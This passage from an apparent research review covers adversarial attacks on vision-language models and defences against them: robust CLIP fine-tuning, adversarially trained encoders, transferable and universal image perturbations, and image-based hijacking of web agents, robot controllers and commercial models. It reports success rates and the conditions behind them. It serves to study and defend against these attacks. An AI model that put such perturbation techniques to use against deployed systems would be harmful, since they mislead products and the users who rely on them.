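The training attack tries to increase both terms, so it pushes the image away from everything the caption mentions, including colours, materials and background. Waseda and colleagues tested two sizes of CLIP with AutoAttack at 4/255, using 1,000 images from each data set. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 16 data sets for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. All of these data sets differ from the ImageNet photographs used in training. The last column is recalculated from their figures.

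| Method | Smaller CLIP, clean | Smaller CLIP, attacked | Larger CLIP, clean | Larger CLIP, attacked | Larger CLIP, attacked, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| QT-AFT | 51.6 | 25.8 | 57.2 | 24.7 | 24.3 |

QT-AFT loses its robust advantage over FARE on the larger model only because of PCAM, a two-class set of medical images. FARE scored 48.0 on PCAM both with and without an attack, which is what happens when a model gives nearly every image the same label, so the unchanged score is not evidence of robustness. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by less than a point.

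Captions did matter in the smaller model. Replacing them with class names cut robust accuracy from 25.8 to 23.3 per cent, and shuffling the caption words cut it to 24.0. Keeping only the nouns made almost no difference, at 25.6.

Waseda and colleagues also retested the text-guided method from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024). That paper reports robust accuracy 23.84 points above FARE's, with a loss of 3.41 points of clean accuracy. In the retest at 4/255, however, the method scored 10.3 per cent under attack and FARE scored 22.4. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the training data differed and the original paper includes tests at the much smaller budget of 1/255, but they do show that a gain at one budget may not hold at another.

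*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to compute the training perturbations, so that the perturbations still work when the wording changes slightly. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) reports that this method trains on captioned web images instead of labelled ImageNet photographs, and keeps both the features and the predictions near the original model's. It also proposes its own limit on how far features may drift, which varies from image to image. All these methods start from a fragile encoder and try to preserve most of what it learned.

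### Attacking the encoder throughout its training

Zeyu Wang and colleagues took a more compute-intensive approach in 2024 with AdvXL. According to Malik and colleagues, AdvXL first trains an encoder on image-text pairs from the web while adversarially perturbing the images, then continues adversarial training on ImageNet. The AdvXLCLIP variants skip the ImageNet stage.

*Double Visual Defense* applies adversarial training to both halves of a VLM. Wang and colleagues trained its vision encoder, ΔCLIP, using CLIP's contrastive loss as the min-max objective. The attacker alters images so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them correctly. The training data came from DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion image-text pairs, and half of the captions were synthetic. The team first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it.

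Most of the training used small images and short attacks to save computation. The encoder started with 112-pixel images and two PGD steps, moved to 224 pixels and three steps, and finished at 336 pixels with four steps. PE's progressive resolution also saves computation by starting with small images.

ΔCLIP scored 60.0 per cent on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best fine-tuned model in the table above. On attacked ImageNet-A it scored 21.6 per cent, seven times the highest score among the fine-tuned models. Part of the gain must come from ΔCLIP having about twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned encoders and taking larger images.

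Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA on top of ΔCLIP, this time with perturbations computed to make the language model predict the wrong next word. When they attacked the resulting model, some of the perturbations formed written words in the picture, as in a typographic attack, because meaningless patterns no longer worked. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a related effect in people, who are more easily fooled by perturbations computed against a robust network. Attacks on a more robust network have to make larger changes to what the picture shows.

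### Eight encoders in the same VLM

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these approaches inside a VLM. They fitted the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with eight encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO captions and accuracy in per cent on TextVQA. "Single" is one Auto-PGD attack at 8/255, and "repeated" is the stronger series of attacks at the same budget.

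| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, single | COCO, repeated | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 38.1 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-H, web then ImageNet | 106.3 | 70.9 | 43.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
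| AdvXL-G, web then ImageNet | 108.4 | 72.2 | 45.3 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web only | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, web only | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-H matched ordinary CLIP on clean COCO images and kept 47 per cent of its caption score under repeated attacks, while FARE kept 16 per cent and CLIP about 1 per cent. A single attack would not have shown the full difference, because FARE still had more than half of AdvXLCLIP-H's score after one attack but less than a third after repeated attacks.

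LLaVA might work better with encoders it was trained around, whereas FARE is designed to fit an already trained VLM. In another test, Malik and colleagues trained all of the language model's weights around each encoder. FARE then scored 117.9 on clean COCO images but still only 46.7 under a single attack at 8/255, while AdvXL-G scored 110.4 and 75.6. Retraining the language model can recover much of what FARE loses on clean images, but it doesn't make the encoder more robust.

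The robust encoders also led to fewer reports of objects that were not in the picture than the fine-tuned ones did. On POPE, LLaVA's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and invented objects, was 86.4 with CLIP, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L, 77.1 with FARE and 74.3 with Sim-CLIP. Malik and colleagues also found that VLMs with robust encoders produced much less toxic text when an attacker altered the image.

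### Losing the ability to read

LLaVA is much worse at reading text in images with several robust encoders than with CLIP, even without an attack. On clean TextVQA images, its score was 28 per cent lower with FARE, 42 per cent lower with Sim-CLIP and 51 per cent lower with AdvXL-H. It could hardly read text at all with the encoder trained only on ImageNet.

ImageNet training probably explains AdvXL-H's low TextVQA score, which is half that of AdvXLCLIP-H. Both encoders trained on web images and captions, but AdvXL-H then went through adversarial training on ImageNet. Recognising a dog breed or a kettle seldom depends on lettering, so that stage doesn't train the encoder to keep the thin strokes that make up a word. Reading helps an encoder match images to web captions, and AdvXLCLIP-H, which had no ImageNet stage, scored within a point of CLIP. AdvXL-H also did worse than AdvXLCLIP-H under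 attack, so the ImageNet stage didn't improve robustness in these tests.

Reading text in images remains a weak point under attack. With AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA answered 42.3 per cent of the questions about words in clean photographs but 17.8 per cent after repeated attacks. Caption scores would therefore overstate how much the best of these encoders helps a developer whose product reads invoices or road signs.

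### Text or scale?

Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together is the critical factor, and that training on images alone doesn't become enough at a larger scale. As evidence they offer an inexpensive test that a developer can run before building a VLM. It trains one matrix *W* to map a robust encoder's output *φᵣ(x)* onto CLIP's own embedding *φ₀(x)* of the same picture, by minimising:

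L(align) = 1 − cos( φ₀(x), W φᵣ(x) )

The mapped encoder can then use CLIP's text embeddings for zero-shot classification, and the tester attacks it with perturbations of up to 1/255. The AdvXL encoders kept high accuracy on a range of data sets, while the encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse. The AdvXL encoders also did better in later tests in LLaVA.

The test seems useful for choosing an encoder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of text. The ImageNet-only encoders were trained on about a million images instead of a web-scale collection, and ViT-B/16 is also much smaller than the AdvXL encoders. Showing that text matters more than scale would require a large encoder trained adversarially on web images without their captions, which the comparison doesn't include.

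### Adversarial training for the language model

Malik and colleagues tried training the language model to cope with attacked images instead of making the encoder robust. They froze an ordinary CLIP encoder, computed perturbations with three PGD steps at 4/255, and trained the projector and the language model to answer correctly. On clean images, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and average question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent. Under repeated attacks, both were still about zero. Wang and colleagues had seen the same problem with ordinary CLIP and described the result as a completely crashed model.

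A likely explanation is that an attack on plain CLIP can change its tokens so much that they no longer describe the picture. A language model trained on these tokens can lower its loss only by relying less on the picture and more on guessing, which would also make it worse on clean images.

The same training improved robustness when the encoder was already robust. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the average caption score under repeated attacks rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy on questions fell from 51.9 to 49.4 per cent. Malik and colleagues get their best results by keeping the encoder frozen at this stage. When they trained it too, the caption score under repeated attacks dropped to 35.1, probably because brief training on LLaVA's data undid some of what the encoder had learned from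 web data.

### Adding noise when the model is in use

Adding random noise to each incoming picture, the defence described earlier, takes much less computation than either kind of training because it leaves the model unchanged. Malik and colleagues found that it also did little harm to performance on clean images.

Malik and colleagues measured how much adding noise to an attacked picture restores the encoder's features. For plain CLIP, the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean pictures was 0.53, and adding noise raised it to 0.71. For the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise hardly changed it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that attacks push a picture's features into an unusual and unstable region, from which random noise tends to bring them back.

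Adding random noise works as a defence only because the encoder doesn't behave like a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, the noise would barely change the score, so the attack would keep its full effect. In the encoder, the attack relies on a particular combination of values that small changes disturb. An attacker who adapts fully to the noise can look for a different combination that survives it, so a developer who publishes both the weights and the method can't count on this defence.

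### How far the LLaVA results reach

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and takes 336-pixel images. Malik and colleagues also tested OpenFlamingo, which is about as old, and AdvXLCLIP-L again did better than CLIP and FARE. Current VLMs often use SigLIP 2 or their own encoders, with larger images and many more tokens. A robust encoder would probably help them too, since their language models also depend on the encoder's tokens, but by how much is unknown.

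Each score under attack comes from 500 images, so if the model is right half the time, the margin of error is about four points either way. The gap between AdvXLCLIP-H and FARE is far too large to be chance. Some smaller differences could be chance, such as those between the caption scores of 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7 after training the language model with one, three and five PGD steps.

The perturbations are also small, at 4/255 in training and up to 8/255 in the main tests. These sizes fit an attacker who wants the picture to look normal to people, but one who doesn't mind visible changes can make much larger ones, cover part of the scene or write on it. Adversarial training doesn't clearly help against written words. Jia and colleagues found that six robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on misleading written labels.

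### Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Wang and colleagues claim robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance", but ΔCLIP's results on unaltered images are mixed. It scored lower than OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels on ImageNet (74.8 against 76.6), ObjectNet (63.3 against 71.7) and ImageNet-A (46.1 against 77.5), but higher on ImageNet-R (91.3 against 89.1) and ImageNet-Sketch (68.3 against 61.0). It also found the right COCO photograph for 49.2 per cent of captions, against 37.1 per cent for CLIP.

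Adversarial training accounts for at most part of the 31-point gap on ImageNet-A. In the same comparison, OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on 400 million pairs from another web collection, scored only 46.5 on ImageNet-A. Differences in data can therefore produce a gap almost as large without adversarial training. ΔCLIP's gains on drawings and captions may also come from its data, its synthetic captions or its larger size. An ordinary encoder with ΔCLIP's size and training data would have settled the question, but Wang and colleagues' table does not include one.

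Malik and colleagues' results have the same problem, though they include a robust encoder of the same size as CLIP, AdvXLCLIP-L. Its average clean caption score was 96.1, compared with 100.3 for CLIP, and its average accuracy on questions was 51.9 per cent, compared with 54.5. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H closed the gap in captions. A developer who can use a larger encoder may get robustness without losing any of CLIP's clean performance, but an ordinary encoder of that size would probably also have done better than CLIP.

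Robustness therefore seems to involve a trade-off that extra data and computation can offset, but that is hard to avoid when computation is fixed. If PE's 86 billion training samples each needed a three-step attack, the encoder would make four passes per sample instead of one, or 344 billion in total. Using small images early in training would reduce the computation per pass, but it would do the same for ordinary training. In one of the largest CIFAR-10 runs, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a robust model needed 300 million synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes.

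Pairing a robust encoder with an ordinary one improves performance on clean images but loses most of the robustness. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA the output of both AdvXL-G and plain CLIP. On clean COCO images, the caption score rose to 125.9, from 110.4 with AdvXL-G alone. Under a single attack at 8/255, the score was 10.9, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 for plain CLIP. The attacker needed only to corrupt CLIP's tokens, because the language model had no way to identify which encoder's output was reliable.

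## Perturbations that carry over between models

A company can keep the weights of its vision-language model secret and still build it on an encoder that anyone can download, such as one of Google's SigLIP models. An attacker who suspects this can compute a perturbation on the public encoder and send the altered picture to the company's product. A perturbation transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was computed on.

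If a product computes *g(f(x))*, where *f* is the vision encoder and *g* is the projector and language model, an attacker who has *f* can look for a change δ that moves *f(x + δ)* far from *f(x)*. Such a change gives *g* misleading tokens, whatever *g* is. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides transfer into two steps. The perturbation must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must then pass through the projector and language model and alter the answer. The first step is almost certain to succeed when the product uses the public encoder unchanged. The second still depends on the language model, which can sometimes recover the right answer from damaged tokens.

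### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers compute perturbations on a source model, often called the surrogate, and then give the altered images to a target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred such attacks on image classifiers and found no common standard for comparing them.

The benchmark's attack success rate counts every altered image that the target mislabels, including those it would have mislabelled unaltered. Under 15 of 17 attacks in one group, the failure rate of an adversarially trained classifier stayed between 39.7 and 43.6 per cent, although the same attacks varied widely in strength against other targets. So the classifier probably mislabels nearly 40 per cent of these images without any attack.

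An attack's average success rate depends on which target models a study includes. A simple iterative attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6 per cent of images, an older convolutional network on 36.5 per cent and a vision transformer on 7.5 per cent. The average over all 13 targets was 27.7 per cent, or 21.7 per cent without ResNet-50 itself.

The perturbation budget matters even more. Transfer studies often allow 16/255, four times the usual budget for white-box tests on ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ordinary classifiers, using 500 images that every model labelled correctly before perturbation. The table gives average success rates in per cent for plain PGD and for the strongest specialised transfer attack they tested.

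| Attacker's goal and budget | PGD | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| A chosen wrong label, 16/255 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| A chosen wrong label, 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

They argue that success at 16/255 may come from general damage to the picture rather than a weakness the models share. The high figure is still relevant to an attacker who doesn't mind visible changes.

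Preprocessing can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the encoder. If a product halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 within a block cancel out, while four changes of +4 survive in full. A test that gives the target the attacker's exact pixels may therefore overstate the danger to a product. But resizing and compression don't always protect the product. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), a targeted attack on a single model kept an average success rate of 75 per cent after common image transformations.

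Attacks on captions are also hard to score because an image has no single correct caption. Zhang and colleagues asked another VLM to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Two captions of the same unaltered image can differ, and the judge may count such a difference as a successful attack. The researchers did not report a success rate for unaltered images, which would have shown how often this happens.

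### One pattern for many images and models

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every test image. They computed it on a pool of up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders, with a budget of 12/255, and tested it on nine others, including several OpenAI CLIP models, a SigLIP model and a very large encoder trained on MetaCLIP data.

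The success rate is the relative drop in a model's score. Across eight classification sets and the nine encoders, the new pattern averaged 75.6 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best earlier universal pattern. The new pattern's rate was 63.4 per cent on ImageNet and 97.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of very small pictures. It cut retrieval scores on COCO by 66 to 72 per cent.

Using more source encoders raised the average a lot at first, then by less. A pattern computed on one encoder averaged 48.4 per cent, and patterns computed on pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders averaged 69.2, 73.6 and 75.6 per cent.

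Huang and colleagues then tested the pattern on four VLMs whose encoders were not in the pool. The table gives the relative drop in each score, in per cent.

| Model | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, 3 billion | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

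A white-box attack does far more harm than the universal pattern. At a budget of 8/255, the attack by Malik and colleagues cut LLaVA's COCO caption score by 95 per cent, while the universal pattern cut it by 29.6 per cent at a larger budget. However, the universal attacker did not need access to the model or the images in advance.

The claim that one pattern works across models applies only to similar models. All nine encoders learned by matching images with text, and the four VLMs use encoders of the same type. The experiment provides little evidence about encoders trained without text, such as DINOv2. PE was also not among the nine, though it was trained with the same method.

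### The encoder matters more than the language model

In June 2026 Malik and colleagues reported that perturbations carry over between VLMs mainly when the models share a vision encoder, and that sharing a language model adds little. This fits their finding that the damage is already present in the encoder's features before the language model receives them.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested whether visible patches computed on a VLM carry over to a robot controller built on it. The controller, OpenVLA, takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. It was built on Prismatic, a public VLM, and both use the SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders side by side. With patches computed on Prismatic, OpenVLA's task success rate fell from 68.8 to 33.2 per cent. Patches computed on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a CLIP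 encoder, transferred much less well. A shared language model is therefore not enough for transfer this strong, but the comparison does not completely isolate the encoder's effect because Prismatic shares both parts with OpenVLA.

Much of the drop in OpenVLA's success rate came from covering part of the scene. A blank patch alone lowered the rate to 48.2 per cent, so the computed pattern accounts for 15 of the 36 percentage points lost.

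Perturbations can transfer almost completely between closely related models. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), perturbations computed on Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision made a web agent choose the attacker's action in 88.3 per cent of trials when the agent ran on the next version, Phi-3.5 Vision. The two versions have largely the same encoder and preprocessing. Across different model families, the rate was between 4.5 and 23.8 per cent. In LLaVA, the perturbations still made the attacker's command more likely, cutting the loss on it by 32 to 43 per cent, but this seldom changed the agent's choice.

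A shared brand name doesn't reliably show how closely two models are related. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports that perturbations made on one version of MiniGPT-4 had success rates of 90 to 96 per cent on four VLMs of similar architecture. Perturbations made on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL had a success rate of only 20.6 per cent on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL.

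### Why transfer fails between encoder families

Zhang and colleagues looked for a reason in the image regions that each model weights most heavily. For each pair of models, they took each model's top 20 per cent of patches and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The SigLIP encoder's overlap was 0.156 with a large CLIP encoder and 0.095 with a smaller one.

These overlaps are close to chance. If two models each picked 20 of 100 patches at random, they would share four on average and pick 36 different patches between them, an overlap of 4/36, or 0.11. At an overlap of 0.156, about five of the 20 match.

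A perturbation concentrated on regions that matter to the source encoder may miss those that matter to the target. Even between LLaVA and the large CLIP encoder, attention overlapped by only 0.112, so LLaVA may not use the regions that CLIP weights most to write its answer. Attention weights are an imperfect guide, though, because the global tokens that many large vision transformers develop in the background could lower the overlap without affecting what the models recognise.

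Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer, using 1,000 photographs, CLIP as the source model and a perturbation budget of 8/255. According to the judge, their attack changed the captions of LLaVA in 55.4 per cent of cases, InternVL3 in 41.2 and Qwen2.5-VL in 39.0. The best earlier attack changed 46.0, 31.6 and 31.4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from their method treating the budget as an average over the picture, which allows larger changes in some places.

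Making the target model produce a chosen answer is harder still. *Attention Hijacking* computed targeted perturbations on InternVL-2.5 and found that they transferred weakly to Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. Perturbations from three other methods, including PGD, transferred no better.

Visible patches are an exception. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average transfer rate of 0.815 between driving models and more than 0.73 even between dissimilar designs. A model with a different kind of encoder was only slightly better protected. As with OpenVLA, some of this effect may come simply from having a patch in the scene.

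### Robust encoders share some weaknesses

Adversarial training changes which perturbations work, and so which ones transfer. In July 2026 Wang, Zheng and colleagues published a test of LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary CLIP and its robust versions FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP, keeping the language model and projector the same. They computed perturbations of up to 4/255 against the whole system with one encoder, then swapped in another. The table gives the share of 500 questions, all answered correctly before the attack, that the model got wrong because of it.

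| Source encoder | CLIP as target | FARE | TeCoA | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Perturbations computed with CLIP almost never worked against the robust encoders. Perturbations computed with FARE worked against Sim-CLIP in 11.6 per cent of cases, nearly as often as those computed directly on Sim-CLIP, which worked in 12.8 per cent.

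FARE and Sim-CLIP have similar training losses, so they probably have similar weaknesses. Attacks transferred between TeCoA, which trains on class names, and either of the other two are about half as strong as direct attacks. Shared starting weights cannot fully explain this transfer, because all three models were fine-tuned from CLIP, and transfer between CLIP and the tuned models is close to zero.

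The attack in this test was fairly weak. It broke only 35 per cent of answers with ordinary CLIP, while a single Auto-PGD attack by Malik and colleagues at the same budget cut LLaVA's accuracy on the same kind of question by 62 per cent. A stronger attack might transfer better. The test also did not include the more robust AdvXL encoders.

The classifier results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues give less support to their warning that breaking one defence exposes the whole family. Among four adversarially trained classifiers of different designs, PGD attacks transferred in 5.8 per cent of cases on average at 4/255, while direct attacks succeeded in 14 to 42 per cent. PGD attacks also rarely transferred between an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50, despite their shared architecture. They transferred in 0.4 per cent of cases from the ordinary network to the robust one, and in 5.6 per cent the other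 way.

The warning is better founded for purifiers, programs that try to clean a picture before a model processes it. PGD attacks computed on the undefended classifier succeeded against eight purifiers in only 5 to 33 per cent of cases. When the attack took account of one other purifier, its success rate against those eight rose to between 58 and 96 per cent. However, the attacker had access to the classifier behind the purifiers, so only the purifier was unfamiliar.

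### Closed commercial models

A search in October 2026 found no independent measurement of transfer to commercial models. Every rate in the table comes from a paper that presents its own attack, so the researchers had a reason to choose conditions that favored it.

| Model version | Success rate, per cent | Attacker's goal | Paper first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | Any wrong caption | February 2026 |
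| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.8 | Any wrong caption | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | Any wrong caption | February 2026 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | Chosen content | May 2026 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | Chosen content | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | Chosen content | October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash (average) | 66.7 | Chosen content | October 2026 |

The February figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 in a later revision. The May figures come from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026). The October figures come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 image pairs per model.

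Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded much more often on GPT-5.4 than on open models such as Qwen2.5-VL. This does not show that GPT-5.4 is less robust, because they strengthened the attack for commercial models, partly by using three CLIP encoders instead of one to create the perturbations.

A low attack success rate also does not prove that a model is resistant. One earlier attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 25.0 per cent of the time, but the October attack succeeded 55.7 per cent of the time.

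Newer versions were not clearly safer. The rate was about the same on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-4o, and higher on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. By contrast, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the GPT-4.1 ones, but their attack changes the text as well as the picture.

None of the three companies publishes the design of its encoder, so these results can't show whether a shared encoder is responsible. The perturbations may also exploit features that many image-text encoders learn from similar web data.

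### Shared weakness or unreliable transfer?

These results can be read as evidence that a few public encoders spread the same weakness through many products, or that perturbations transfer too unreliably between different model families to be a serious threat.

Perturbations carry over well when the target keeps a public encoder with little or no change, as the Phi results suggest. A developer who adopts a frozen encoder should assume that attackers can compute perturbations on it, even if the rest of the system is private. Perturbations also carry over, to a lesser degree, among encoders trained by matching images with text, where one pattern at 12/255 did substantial damage.

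The second reading fits attackers who hold a single model from another family, use small budgets and want one particular answer. Their success rates are often below 25 per cent, but an unreliable attack can still be dangerous. If each of 100 altered pictures had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of success, the lowest rate in the web-agent study, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one worked. The high rates on commercial models suggest that attackers can overcome some of the differences between families by using several source encoders, at least when they can choose from many images and accept an approximate result.

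### What several encoders protect against

Some developers feed the output of two encoders into one language model. This gives little protection against an attacker who can obtain both, as happened with OpenVLA, whose pair of encoders was also available in Prismatic. Adding a fragile encoder to a robust one can even make a system less robust, as Malik and colleagues found when they joined CLIP to AdvXL-G in LLaVA.

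Running two models and comparing their answers is more promising. A perturbation computed on LLaVA with plain CLIP changed none of 500 answers when FARE replaced CLIP, so a disagreement between the two systems would often reveal the attack. The comparison doesn't show which answer is right, and it fails if the attacker computes one perturbation against both models.

The encoders also need to have different weaknesses. Two CLIP-type models from different companies may be vulnerable to the same universal pattern, and FARE and Sim-CLIP fail on many of the same pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that choosing at random between similar defences gives little protection for the same reason. An encoder trained without text might add more variety, but none of these experiments measured transfer from CLIP-type encoders to a VLM that uses only an encoder of this kind.

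Using several encoders together protects much less against written words than against pixel perturbations. Handwritten notes misled many encoders in the SCAM tests, so an attacker doesn't need to know which encoder a product uses.
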